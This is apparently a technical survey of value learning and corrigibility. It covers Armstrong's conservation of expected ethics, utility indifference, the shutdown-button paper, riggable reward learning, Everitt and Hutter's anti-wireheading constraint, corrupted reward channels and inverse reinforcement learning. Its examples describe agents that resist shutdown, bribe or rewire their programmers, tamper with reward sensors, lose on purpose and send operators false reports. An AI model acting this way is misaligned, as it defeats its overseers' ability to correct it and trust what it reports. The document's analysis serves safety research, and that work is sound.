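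An agent may know that the evidence will change its mind, but it can't know in which direction. This is called "conservation of expected evidence", a name that comes from a post on the forum LessWrong. It is close to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's principle that, roughly, anyone who knows what their probabilities will be should have those probabilities now.

Armstrong asked for the same with values. With *C*(*u*) again meaning that *u* is correct, conservation of expected ethics requires, for every *u* and every action *a*,

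$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(C(u)\mid a)\big]=P(C(u))$$

This condition combines the equation that follows from the axioms with the assumption missing from Dewey's footnote. An honest question can satisfy it. If both answers are equally likely, the probability of *u*<sub>c</sub> will move to 0 or 1, but its expected value remains 0.5. The agent that foresees "cake" but still gives *u*<sub>c</sub> probability 0.5 violates the condition, because asking would raise the expected probability to 1. To satisfy it, the agent must give *u*<sub>c</sub> probability 1 as soon as it can foresee the answer, and it then bakes the cake whether or not it asks.

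Ryan Carey pointed out that the idea is roughly what the philosopher Frank Arntzenius had called "Weak Desire Reflection" in 2008. In 2016, Everitt and Hutter derived a consistency constraint from the same idea for agents that learn from rewards.

The condition also matters for comparing utility functions. Adding a constant to one candidate makes no difference to an agent that can't affect the candidates' probabilities. If the agent can affect them, the constant gives it an incentive to change them. If 10 is added to *u*<sub>c</sub> in every world, and the agent again foresees the answer "cake", asking is worth 11 and not asking is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 3 = 6.5. The agent now asks, although *u*<sub>c</sub> ranks all the outcomes as it did before. Under conservation of expected ethics, the constant adds the same expected amount to the value of every action, so it doesn't affect which one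 the agent chooses.

### Statements that mix values and facts

The condition fails for statements that combine values with facts. Suppose the agent can make either three of one thing or one of the other, and will learn which is easier to make before it has to act. If it stays undecided about its values, it will make three of the easier one, for an expected score of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

Suppose that a reliable source is ready to tell the agent that the moral value is the hard one. If the agent heard this, it would make one of the hard option and score 1, so it prefers not to listen. The agent still satisfies conservation of expected ethics. Because cake is as likely to be hard as easy, the expected probability of *u*<sub>c</sub> is 0.5 whether or not the agent listens.

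Listening does change what the agent will value once it learns which option is easy. If death turns out to be easy, an agent that has listened gives *u*<sub>d</sub> probability 0, while one that hasn't gives it 0.5. Armstrong therefore required the equality to hold given any fact *h*:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(C(u)\mid h,a)\big]=P(C(u)\mid h)$$

An agent that meets this condition must give *u*<sub>d</sub> probability 0 when death is easy, even if it has avoided the source. It chooses the hard option whether or not it has avoided the source, so it gains nothing by doing so.

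Armstrong believed that nobody had published this condition before, but he didn't know how to design an agent that meets it. He also suspected that it might be too strong unless designers limit which facts count, and bribery shows why they must. If *h* is the fact that the programmer said "cake", the condition requires the agent to trust this answer equally whether it bribed the programmer or asked honestly. Since bribery makes the answer more likely, the expected probability of *u*<sub>c</sub> can be the same for both actions only if that probability is the same after "cake" as after "death". The agent could then learn nothing from its programmer. The condition makes sense for facts that the agent's actions don't influence, such as which option is easy.

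The version without *h* is too weak in another way. *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough* (Armstrong, 2016) lists several actions that satisfy it. The agent can ask people a question casually or emphatically. It can also build a robot that rewires people at random to give one answer or the other, or a robot that predicts what people will say and rewires them to say the opposite. If the two answers were equally likely before the rewiring, they remain equally likely after it. The version with *h* rules out both robots, provided one of the facts is what people would have said if left alone.

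### Paying the agent for a change of values

Armstrong couldn't say how to build an agent that meets the stronger condition, so he turned to a simpler design. The agent follows one utility function at a time, and a signal can switch it to another. The difficulty is stopping the agent from blocking or causing the signal.

The remedy comes from an earlier proposal, Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010), which describes a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the slightest hint of defection. A capable AI would try to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed adjusting the AI's utility function to make it indifferent to the explosion. He preferred this to giving the AI the false belief that nobody will ever press the detonator, since false beliefs might have unpredictable effects in a very intelligent system.

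To apply this to a change of values, suppose the agent follows *u* and a signal tells it to follow *v*. Let *u* → *v* mean that the signal gets through, and *u* → *u* that it fails for good. The designers build in a tiny chance of failure so that the agent can calculate what it would have achieved without the change. When the signal arrives, the agent's utility function becomes

$$v-\mathbb{E}(v\mid u\to v)+\mathbb{E}(u\mid u\to u)$$

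*Proper value learning through indifference*, a 2014 post, describes an adjustment to the agent's utility when its goal changes. The adjustment subtracts what the agent expects to achieve under its new goal and adds what it would have expected under the old one, plus a constant left over from earlier changes. The post presents this as compensating the agent for the change with utility.

Suppose *u* counts cakes and *v* counts deaths. The agent expects to make one cake without the change and to cause three deaths after it. Its expected utility after the change is 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, the same as without the change. If it prepares beforehand so that it can cause five deaths, its expected utility is still 5 − 5 + 1 = 1. The agent therefore has no reason to hurry, block or prepare for the change.

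Armstrong's theorem states that the agent acts as a pure *u*-maximizer before the change and as a pure *v*-maximizer after it, and gains no utility by blocking or encouraging the change. The proof assumes that the agent can't achieve unlimited utility. Until the signal arrives, the agent plans as if the signal never will. If it can bake two cakes today or three next week, and it knows that its goal will change tomorrow, it still waits, and so never bakes any. Everitt and colleagues' later correctable agent, on the grid of rocks and diamonds, plans in a similar way.

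The agent is indifferent only to goal changes made in the way its designers specified. It still has a reason to resist anyone who tries to alter its goal by other means.

### What an indifferent agent neglects

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) studies indifference in a smaller problem, that of an agent with a shutdown button. The paper calls a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. According to Arbital's *Utility indifference*, a button that switches an agent between two utility functions is also the most basic form of value learning from observation.

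In their model, the agent acts, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. *U*<sub>N</sub> is its normal utility function, and *U*<sub>S</sub> rewards shutting down safely. A plain switch from one to the other works badly. If shutting down scores too low, the agent will pay a price to prevent the press. If it scores too high, the agent may do something harmful so that the programmers press the button. Soares and colleagues therefore add an adjustment to *U*<sub>S</sub> that depends on the first action *a*:

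$$f(a)=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid\text{not pressed};a]-\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid\text{pressed};a]$$

The agent now assigns the same value to both cases, whether or not someone presses the button. That value is the *U*<sub>N</sub> it would expect if nobody did. The agent won't give up any utility to change the probability of a press, and it still shuts down when the button is pressed.

But its first action now depends only on expected *U*<sub>N</sub> without a press. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will always choose the action that is better on this measure, however small the gain and however bad the result would be after a press. In their example, an agent writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. It could make the machines stop safely when somebody presses the button, but it won't spend even a moment on this, because if the machines can't stop, *U*<sub>S</sub> falls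 and the adjustment rises by exactly the same amount.

A value learner built this way neglects the equipment that updates its values, because that equipment affects only what happens after its values change. Soares's animatronics builder removes its learning framework to protect its present ratings. An indifferent agent has no such motive, but it might dismantle the framework for spare parts or build other agents without one. More generally, it will sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain in what it values now. Armstrong accepts this consequence of indifference but concedes that it may be undesirable. It seems a serious defect in an agent that is meant to start with the wrong values.

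In another example from *Corrigibility*, a coin toss is worth 10 according to *U*<sub>N</sub> if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. It could also build a small arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected *U*<sub>N</sub>, given that the button isn't pressed, is 10. The agent builds the arm, although the arm has no effect on the coin. On a larger scale, the same reasoning could lead an agent to take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown whenever they fail. If it couldn't reach the button, it might commit itself to behaving destructively after bad luck so that the programmers would press it.

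Soares and colleagues think a different way of evaluating "if nobody pressed the button" might fix the problem in the coin example. They are less hopeful about the neglected machinery, because the method centers on compensating the agent for whatever it loses after a press. Armstrong, also an author of *Corrigibility*, suggests in his own paper that a small change to indifference may resolve these problems, but he doesn't say what the change is.

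### Riggable and influenceable learning

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) return to agents with a probability distribution over goals. They define a learning process as a rule that gives each complete history a probability distribution over reward functions. This rule is the counterpart of Dewey's *P*<sub>2</sub>. Their reward functions score complete histories, so they are utility functions in the sense used here.

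A learning process is *unriggable* if the probability-weighted average of the reward functions the agent could end up with is the same for every policy, and *riggable* otherwise. Unriggability is a slightly different form of conservation of expected ethics.

A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the environment alone fixes how probable each reward function is, and the history serves only as evidence about the environment. For an environment μ, a reward function *R* and a complete history *h*,

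$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

An environment here specifies how the world would respond to any action, including what each person would answer if asked, so it is close to the commenter's idea of a possible world. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

As an illustration, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whichever goal the parent names. Banking brings a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. The child always follows the same rule, but its beliefs about the parents determine what kind of learning this is:

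| What the child believes | Kind of learning | Effect of choosing a parent |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, on one career or the other | uninfluenceable | none, since both would give the same answer |
| Each parent is equally likely to name either career, independently of the other | unriggable but influenceable | decides the career when the parents would disagree, but doesn't change the odds |
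| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | riggable | decides the career |

Influenceable learning can go badly wrong even when it is unriggable. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to want its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions but not the sides, much as the robot rewires people to give the opposite answer. The chance that it will end up wanting white to win is one half either way. The agent makes the swap because it will then want its opponent to win, and losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

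Riggable learning can also lead an agent to take an action that is certain to be worse than an alternative under every reward function it might adopt. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor, and that asking the mother costs 1 under both reward functions. The child still asks the mother, because it would get 10 − 1 = 9 as a banker and only 1 as a doctor. Yet asking the father would score 10 under the banker function and 1 under the doctor function, while asking the mother scores 9 and 0.

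Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never does this when it acts optimally. They also prove that any riggable process can produce this behavior after a suitable relabelling of its reward functions, such as adding constants to them as in the cake example. A riggable process may therefore seem harmless only because of the particular numbers in its reward functions.

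### The same failures in trained agents

Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a small grid with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each move by trial and error. Money worth 10 to a banker lies one step north of the starting square, and a stethoscope worth 1 to a doctor lies one step south. The father stands one step to the west and the mother two steps to the east. Every step costs 0.1. The standard agent learns its goal from the first parent it visits and stays at 50–50 if it visits neither. A comparison agent uses the rule that the correct goal is whatever the mother would say. The scores in the table take the mother's answer as correct:

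| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Its score | Comparison agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | visits nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each may say either, independently | visits the father, who is nearer, and obeys him | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, on either career | visits the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 |

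When both parents would say doctor, the agent behaves like the agent that avoids hearing "cake". It calculates that it earns 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9, because it has never heard that it should be a doctor. When the mother would say banker, it crosses the grid to hear an answer it could already predict.

The grid is tiny, and the learning rules were chosen to display these faults, so the results don't show how common such behavior would be in practice. They do show that an agent can find these policies through ordinary trial and error, without an elaborate plan to deceive anyone, if the scoring favors them.

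### Learning from what people would have said

The comparison agent uses a general repair, which Armstrong and colleagues explain with an envelope like Bostrom's. If the agent has to follow whatever message the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the message itself, as Bostrom warned. The instruction becomes safe if it refers to what somebody would have written in an hour's time if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent could still write its own message, but it would not learn from this what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

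The same method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Designers pick a default policy and define the correct reward function as the one the original process would have produced under that policy. On the grid, the default policy is to walk straight to the mother.

*Value learners and wireheading* makes a related suggestion for an agent that flags the 9s in a set of handwritten digits and learns from human corrections. The agent would predict the corrections it will receive using a model that leaves out its own influence on them. The model doesn't have to be accurate. The essay also suggests testing such designs by asking whether the agent would expect to gain from pressing a magic button that rewrites human brains.

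These repairs remove the agent's influence over its goal without ensuring that the goal is good. The mother's answer counts as correct on the grid only because the designers chose that default. Armstrong and colleagues also prove that for any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, over a large enough set of environments, that leads to the same optimal behavior. The theorem applies to the chess example, so an agent could learn its goal in an uninfluenceable way and still lose on purpose. The equivalent process may use strange reward functions. In the career example, when both parents would say banker, it gives the child 1.5 times the banker function minus half the doctor function.

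Language models that learn from their users' feedback can have a similar incentive, since manipulating the user may earn them better feedback. Everitt and colleagues had called this feedback tampering. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) instead calls the cases it examines "feedback gaming", because the model exploits flaws in how users give feedback. It reserves "tampering" for deeper and more lasting effects, such as changes in what users want, but notes that the same mathematics can describe both.

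Uninfluenceable learning also conflicts with correcting an agent later. Armstrong and colleagues expect that if people can modify a learning process while the agent is running, the process will almost certainly be riggable. To prevent this, designers must decide a great deal in advance, including exactly what counts as "asking" and as a "parent".

*Corrigibility* gives an example in which programmers tell an agent to maximize the internal satisfaction of all humans, and expect to correct any alarming behavior by expressing their dissatisfaction. The agent has a reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it will resist being switched off, because then it could no longer drug anyone. Later work on the "off-switch game" identified conditions under which uncertainty does give an agent a reason to accept shutdown. The agent in *Corrigibility*, however, is uncertain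 only about what satisfies people, and the programmers' mistake was to make satisfaction the goal.

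## Learning a utility function from the reward signal

The agents in Armstrong's examples learn their goals by asking people questions. Rewards are easier to supply than answers, because the operator (the person whose preferences the agent is meant to serve) only has to give a high number for good results and a low one for bad results. But a capable agent may seize control of the reward signal. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) tried to keep the convenience of rewards while removing the motive to tamper with them. Their agent treats the reward as evidence about a hidden utility function, and it may take only those actions that it estimates will not corrupt this evidence.

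### Two rewards and two sets of beliefs

The model covers a single decision. The agent takes an action *a*, which leads to a world state *s* that includes the condition of the agent's sensors. The operator evaluates *s* with a true utility function *u*\*, which the agent doesn't know, to produce the inner reward *ř* = *u*\*(*s*). A delusion function *d<sub>s</sub>* then maps *ř* to the reward the agent observes, *r* = *d<sub>s</sub>*(*ř*). If the sensors work, *d<sub>s</sub>* leaves *ř* unchanged. If the agent has rigged them to report 1, *d<sub>s</sub>* turns every inner reward into 1, much as the delusion box replaces observations.

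The agent has two sets of beliefs. *B* covers the world and the sensors: *B*(*s* | *a*) is the probability that action *a* leads to state *s*, and *B*(*r* | *s*) is the probability of then observing reward *r*. *C* covers the operator's goal. It gives each candidate utility function a prior probability *C*(*u*), and from these follows the probability that the true function assigns the value *r* to state *s*:

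$$C(r\mid s)=\sum_{u\,:\,u(s)=r}C(u)$$

*B* therefore predicts what the sensor will report, while *C* predicts what an accurate sensor would report. In a chess game where the sensor is stuck at 1, *B*(1 | *s*) is 1 for every board position, but *C*(1 | *s*) is still the total probability of the candidate utility functions that classify the position as a win.

After observing *r*, the agent discards every candidate utility function that would have given the state a value other than *r* and rescales the probabilities of the rest to add up to 1. This gives the utility posterior, *C*(*u* | *s*, *r*). The update treats the observed reward as the inner reward and makes no allowance for tampering. Everitt and Hutter justify this by arguing that their finished agent won't tamper.

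### Why treating reward as evidence is not enough

Without any further restriction, the agent takes the action with the highest value of

$$V(a)=\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\sum_{r}B(r\mid s)\sum_{u}C(u\mid s,r)\,u(s)$$

The formula scores each future with the weights the agent will have after seeing the reward, so it avoids the naive error from the cake-or-death example. But the innermost sum is always equal to *r*. Every candidate that survives the update assigns the state the value *r*, so their average is *r* too. What remains is

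$$V(a)=\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\sum_{r}B(r\mid s)\,r$$

which is the expected observed reward. The agent chooses exactly as a reinforcement learner would. (The step needs at least one candidate that assigns *r* to the state, since otherwise the posterior is undefined.)

Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with a chess agent that can either reach a neutral position or lose, and can set its sensor to any value. It considers two utility functions, both of which assign 0 to the neutral position. The true function, *u*<sub>1</sub>, has a prior of 2/3 and assigns −1 to a loss. The other, *u*<sub>2</sub>, has a prior of 1/3 and assigns 1 to a loss. If the agent loses and fixes its sensor at 1, only *u*<sub>2</sub> fits the reading, so the agent will be certain that it was supposed to lose. It values this future at 1 and the neutral position at 0, so it chooses to lose.

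### The consistency constraint

The remedy restricts the agent's options. An action is consistency-preserving if, for every state *s* that it could lead to and every reward *r*,

$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)$$

The agent then takes the consistency-preserving action with the highest *V*. Designers may be unable to tell from a neural network's internal state whether it believes its sensors are intact. But the constraint only requires them to compare two probabilities, which they can do if they can query the agent's beliefs.

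The theorem that this removes the motive to tamper has a short proof. Take any state *s* that a permitted action can reach and any candidate *u*. Only one reward, *u*(*s*), fits this candidate. If the agent observes that reward, Bayes' rule changes the candidate's probability from *C*(*u*) to *C*(*u*) divided by *C*(*u*(*s*) | *s*). After any other reward, the probability is 0. Before it sees the reward, the agent therefore expects to give *u* the probability

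$$B(u(s)\mid s)\times\frac{C(u)}{C(u(s)\mid s)}=C(u)$$

The *B* term cancels against the *C* term below the line because the constraint makes them equal. The expected posterior thus equals the prior, which is a form of Armstrong's conservation of expected ethics. Substituting this into *V* gives

$$V(a)=\sum_s B(s\mid a)\sum_u C(u)\,u(s)$$

The agent's choice among its permitted actions no longer depends on the observed reward. It prefers whichever action is best for the world according to its prior over utility functions, so it gains nothing by changing what the sensor reports.

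For a small example with invented numbers, suppose a robot can tidy a desk in a way the operator may or may not like. The result is worth 1 according to *u*<sub>1</sub> and 0 according to *u*<sub>2</sub>, and each has a prior of 0.5. The robot can leave its sensor alone or fix it at 1 while it tidies:

| Action | Reward 1 according to *B* | Reward 1 according to *C* | Value without the constraint | Permitted? |
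|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy, sensor intact | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| Tidy, sensor fixed at 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | no |

The unconstrained robot tampers, while the constrained one tidies without tampering. The constrained robot can still learn from the result, because only the average of its possible conclusions has to match its prior. If it observes a reward of 1, for example, it becomes certain of *u*<sub>1</sub>. Everitt and Hutter compare tampering to looking for milk in a fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

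Maximizing the last formula directly would also prevent wireheading in a single decision. Over many decisions, however, the agent would either keep its prior forever or maximize a different average of the candidate utility functions at each step. In the second case, it would judge the future by its present weights and try to avoid learning, like Soares's builder of animatronic figures. Everitt and Hutter therefore kept the future posterior in *V* and put the safeguard against wireheading in a separate constraint.

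### The chess example again, and an experiment

With the constraint, the chess agent values an honest loss at 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3. The neutral position is still worth 0, so the agent no longer loses on purpose.

The paper adds that two kinds of tampering would also be consistency-preserving, fixing the sensor at 0 and swapping 1 with −1. That is correct for the neutral position, where the reward is 0 anyway, but not for the lost one. In the lost position, *C* gives −1 a probability of 2/3 and 1 a probability of 1/3, whereas a swapped sensor makes *B* give −1 a probability of 1/3 and 1 a probability of 2/3. A sensor fixed at 0 reports a number that neither candidate allows. The definition therefore excludes both actions. This matters because if the agent could swap the signals and lose, the expected reward would be 1/3, and it would lose deliberately. The error is in the example and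 does not affect the theorem.

Everitt and Hutter also ran a small simulation. Its 20 states combined five conditions of the world with four conditions of the sensor, which could be intact, inverted, stuck at −3 or stuck at 3. Rewards were whole numbers from −3 to 3. They built ten candidate utility functions from constants, straight lines and sine waves, and gave simpler functions higher prior probability. Each agent could move to any state.

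The reinforcement learner always chose a state where the sensor was stuck at 3. The constrained agent first had to work out *C* from *B*, which it did with high precision using two states that the experimenters guaranteed to be free of tampering. Under most settings, it was then permitted to choose only states with an intact sensor.

The simulation shows that the calculations can be done, but it is weak evidence about whether the method would work elsewhere. The experimenters built *B* from a distribution over the same ten utility functions, so a matching *C* was certain to exist. The agent also predicted the effect of each sensor condition exactly. An agent that learned about its sensors from experience might get either part wrong.

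The paper compares its agent with three others:

| Agent | Easy to control? | Avoids wireheading? | What designers must specify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | yes | no | nothing |
| Agent with a fixed utility function of the state | no | yes | the utility function |
| Value learner in general | depends | depends | the probability of each utility function given any observation |
| Constrained agent | yes | yes | the prior *C*(*u*) |

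The last row looks better than it should, because the prior *C*(*u*) requires a pool of candidate utility functions that includes an adequate one. Dewey's proposal also needed such a pool, and nobody knew how to supply it. Here the prior must also agree with *B*.

### What the theorem assumes

Everitt and Hutter assume that *B* and *C* agree in every state where the sensors are intact. Real reward channels are noisy, though, and even a little noise breaks exact agreement. Suppose *C* assigns reward 1 a probability of 0.9, and the channel flips the signal 1% of the time. Then *B* assigns it 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892, so the constraint forbids an honest action.

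Everitt and Hutter also assume that the agent always has at least one permitted action. But the constraint applies to every state an action might reach, however improbable. If each action carries a one-in-a-million chance of a broken sensor, the agent generally has no permitted actions left. An agent with a prior like AIXI's, which gives some weight to every computable possibility, would probably have none either. They ask whether approximate agreement would be enough, and whether the condition could hold on average over states instead of in each one. A looser rule might allow some tampering, and they don't calculate how much.

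Everitt and Hutter also assume that the sensors stay intact unless the agent deliberately interferes with them. The theorem shows that the constrained agent has no reason to interfere, and with this assumption it follows that the agent won't. They acknowledge that the agent might still disable a sensor by accident, or that somebody else might disable one. They expect accidents to be rare, since disabling a sensor usually takes effort that the agent could spend on something else.

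If the desk-tidying robot swaps 0 and 1 in its sensor, *B* still gives reward 1 a probability of 0.5, so the constraint permits the swap and the robot is indifferent to it. But if it makes the swap and the operator likes the result, the robot will observe a 0 and become certain of the wrong utility function. Armstrong had raised the same problem in 2016 with his example of a robot that makes people say the opposite of what they would have said. In the simulation, the uneven prior usually excluded inverted sensors, but the constraint does not rule them out when the candidates are evenly balanced.

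Everitt and Hutter suggest that an agent would prefer accurate signals, because altering a signal can never make it more informative. This can't be demonstrated in their model, since the agent acts once, before it sees any reward, and has no later decision that the information could improve. For the same reason, the theorem doesn't cover whether the agent would seek information to serve its operator better.

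Because the model covers only a single decision, it also doesn't show a possible conflict between the constraint and the value function. *V* still scores tampering highest, and only the constraint prevents it. Over a longer period, an agent that plans by *V* might prefer a successor without the constraint. Whether building such a successor would be consistency-preserving depends on how the term is defined for multiple steps, which the paper leaves to future work.

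### Where the prior would come from

Everitt and Hutter propose obtaining a *C* that agrees with *B* by starting from the agent's existing predictions of reward. Designers find a few states that are certainly free of tampering, perhaps by running the agent under supervision. In each state, they require *C*(*r* | *s*) to equal *B*(*r* | *s*), which gives one linear equation for every possible reward. For example, if the agent gives a reward of 3 a probability of 0.4 in some state, the candidate utility functions that assign 3 to that state must have a total probability of 0.4. The equations from another state may distinguish between those candidates.

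With *n* candidates and *k* reward levels, designers need at least *n*/*k* such states. For ten candidates and seven levels, the minimum is two, which is the number the simulation uses. The method works for a finite pool that contains a good match for *B*. Everitt and Hutter leave open what happens if no prior over the pool matches exactly, or if the pool is infinite.

Designers could instead start from *C* and derive *B*, but they would then have to specify how each sensor state changes the inner reward. If they could do that, they could tell the agent to maximize the inner reward directly and would hardly need the constraint. A third idea is to give *B* and *C* separate priors that favor short programs, in the hope that the two would agree closely enough.

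The choice of candidates also matters because a utility function of the state can depend on the condition of the sensors, and so can assign high utility to a sensor stuck at 1. Such a candidate always fits the observed reward, with or without tampering. The theorem guarantees only that the agent maximizes the weighted average of its candidates, so if enough of the weight is on such functions, the agent still has an incentive to wirehead. Everitt and Hutter call this direct wireheading.

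The incentive to tamper with the sensors disappears if every candidate utility function ignores their condition. If their condition can change the value that any candidate assigns by at most ε, it can change the agent's expected utility by only about ε. One suggested pool of candidates contains functions that score each short stretch of the state's description and add up the scores, so that a small sensor can contribute only a little. This requires the layout of the description to resemble that of the world, and the operator to care about all parts of the world roughly equally. The second condition seems unlikely for most human goals.

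### Corrupted reward channels

A year later, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) kept the distinction between true and observed reward but dropped the consistency constraint. Their agents act over many steps. Each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a fixed corruption function determines the reward the agent observes there. Corruption includes accidents and design mistakes as well as tampering. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. In another, taken from a real experiment, an agent in a boat-racing game scored highly by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets while losing every race.

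Everitt and colleagues measure an agent by its regret, the true reward it loses compared with an agent that knows which environment it is in. They prove that if there are no limits on how rewards can be corrupted, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest possible. For each environment, there is another whose true rewards are 1 minus the original ones and whose corruption function produces identical observations. An agent behaves the same way in both, so whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. The house robot, for example, can't tell whether the shower's reward is false or whether the shower is the one place where the reward is true.

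An agent that merely treats reward as evidence can still do badly under favorable assumptions. Suppose that at most two states are corrupt, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and high rewards are common. After exploring, the agent settles in the state that seems best given its observations. But it could have made the same observations in an environment where that state has the lowest true reward and the state with the lowest observed reward has the highest true reward. If ten states might be corrupt, the agent could lose 0.9 per step out of a possible 1, as much as an ordinary reinforcement learner could.

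This is a worst case, and the agent may consider it very improbable. It also doesn't contradict the 2016 theorem, which concerns what the agent has a reason to do and assumes that rewards are accurate unless the agent interferes. But it shows how heavily the theorem depends on that assumption. If an agent is unsure which states are corrupt, *B* and *C* will generally differ in every state it is unsure about, and the constraint would confine it to states already known to be safe.

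The 2017 paper proposes two other remedies. In the first, which it calls decoupled feedback, the agent can learn about a state's reward while in a different state. Suppose there are two states, each with a reward of 0 or 1, and at most one gives false reports. If both states report that the first is worth 0 and the second 1, the reports must be true, because otherwise both states would be giving false reports. A reinforcement learner receives a report about each state only while in that state. If it receives the same values, it can rule out only one of the four possibilities, that the first state is worth 1 and the second 0.

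More generally, if at most *q* states are corrupt, the agent can learn every true reward provided it can receive reports about each state either from a safe state or from more than 2*q* states, since most of those reports will then be correct. An agent that treats reward as evidence then loses almost no true reward per step in the long run. Stories about distant situations, or careful human evaluations in a secure laboratory, might provide such reports. The result covers only faults that depend on the agent's state when it receives a report, so it doesn't cover an evaluator who makes the same mistake everywhere.

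The second remedy, the quantilizer Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, needs no extra information. It picks at random among options that score above some threshold instead of taking the highest-scoring one. If good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones, it will probably pick a good one. When at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and the other assumptions hold, its regret is at most about 0.06 per step.

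Everitt and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was truly worth 0, while each goal tile was worth 0.9 and most other tiles 0.1. They ran each agent 100 times for a million steps:

| Agent | Goal tiles | Average observed reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1 | 0.923 | 0.009 |
| Quantilizer, threshold 0.2 | 1 | 0.838 | 0.378 |
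| Quantilizer, threshold 0.8 | 1 | 0.979 | 0.049 |
| Q-learning | 4 | 0.924 | 0.009 |
| Quantilizer, threshold 0.2 | 4 | 0.918 | 0.738 |
| Quantilizer, threshold 0.8 | 4 | 0.915 | 0.765 |

With four goal tiles, a random pick among the five high-scoring tiles finds a goal tile 80% of the time, which roughly accounts for the result. With one goal tile, picking at random between it and the corrupt tile would give about 0.45. The threshold of 0.8, which the theory recommends for a grid of this size, did far worse, though having a single goal tile also violates the assumption that high rewards are common. Results varied widely between runs because a quantilizer that happens to pick the corrupt tile stays there.

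The 2017 model fixes the corruption function in advance. Everitt and colleagues leave open the case where the agent's own actions change that function, for instance by building a delusion box, although the 2016 constraint was meant to handle this case.

Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, return to agents that act repeatedly and can alter themselves. They define misalignment as the expected gap between the agent's utility and the designer's, with both on a common scale, over the histories that the agent's behavior produces. A year later they replaced that report with the paper that uses causal influence diagrams. There, Everitt and colleagues look for designs that have no incentive to tamper, instead of forbidding actions that fail a test.

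The idea of learning the goal from feedback also continued in a simpler form, with reward models. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) outlined a research direction based on them. A single fitted reward function has no *C* to compare with *B*, so the 2016 theorem doesn't apply to it.

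## Learning from a human who knows the goal

People reveal what they want through their ordinary behavior as well as through the rewards they give. Someone who makes coffee every morning presumably wants coffee. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behavior and looks for a reward function that the behavior would maximize, whereas reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for behavior that earns a lot of reward.

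### Many goals fit the same behavior

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published an early treatment in 2000, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which describes all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Each state *s* has a reward, states can recur, and γ is again the discount factor. Let *V*(*s*) be the total discounted reward that a person can expect from state *s* by following the policy π. As Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives, the policy is optimal exactly when no other action leads to better states on average:

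$$\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,\pi(s))\,V(s')\;\ge\;\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\qquad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a$$

Now suppose that every state has the same reward *c*. Then *V* is *c*/(1 − γ) everywhere, the two sides are equal, and the condition holds whatever the person does. Making coffee and staying in bed, for example, are both optimal. The constant reward function therefore fits all behavior and gives us no information about the person.

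More sensible reward functions can be just as hard to tell apart. The morning walk to the kitchen fits a desire for coffee, warmth or company. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, Ng and Russell chose among the candidates by preferring a reward function under which the observed behavior beats the alternatives by a wide margin. This excludes the constant function, but a tie-breaking rule isn't evidence about what the person wants.

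Some of the ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward doesn't change which behavior is best. Some of it disappears if the learner can watch the person in other surroundings, such as after the coffee machine has been moved to a cold, empty room. But within a single situation, learning can stall. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves this for two candidate goals when every action that is best for the true goal is also among the best for the other. Suppose only one action is best for the true goal, but that action and two others tie for best under the other goal. If the learner starts at 50–50 and assumes that people pick at random among the best actions, seeing the person take the shared action raises the probability of the true goal only to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5/3) = 0.75. If exactly the same actions are best for both goals, the probability stays at 0.5.

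Soares also objected that human preferences can't always be captured in terms of observations. In his example, an operator has a friend who must go into hiding. The system can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, spend the savings on improving the operator's life, and report that the friend is safe. An operator who trusts the report may prefer what they see in the second case, although hardly anyone who knew the facts would prefer that outcome.

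This is the delusion box problem, except that the operator receives the false observations instead of the agent. Hibbard's remedy, defining utility over the world instead of the observations, solves only part of it. The learner also has to work out what the operator believes. Otherwise it may take the operator's contentment as evidence that the friend's safety doesn't matter to the operator.

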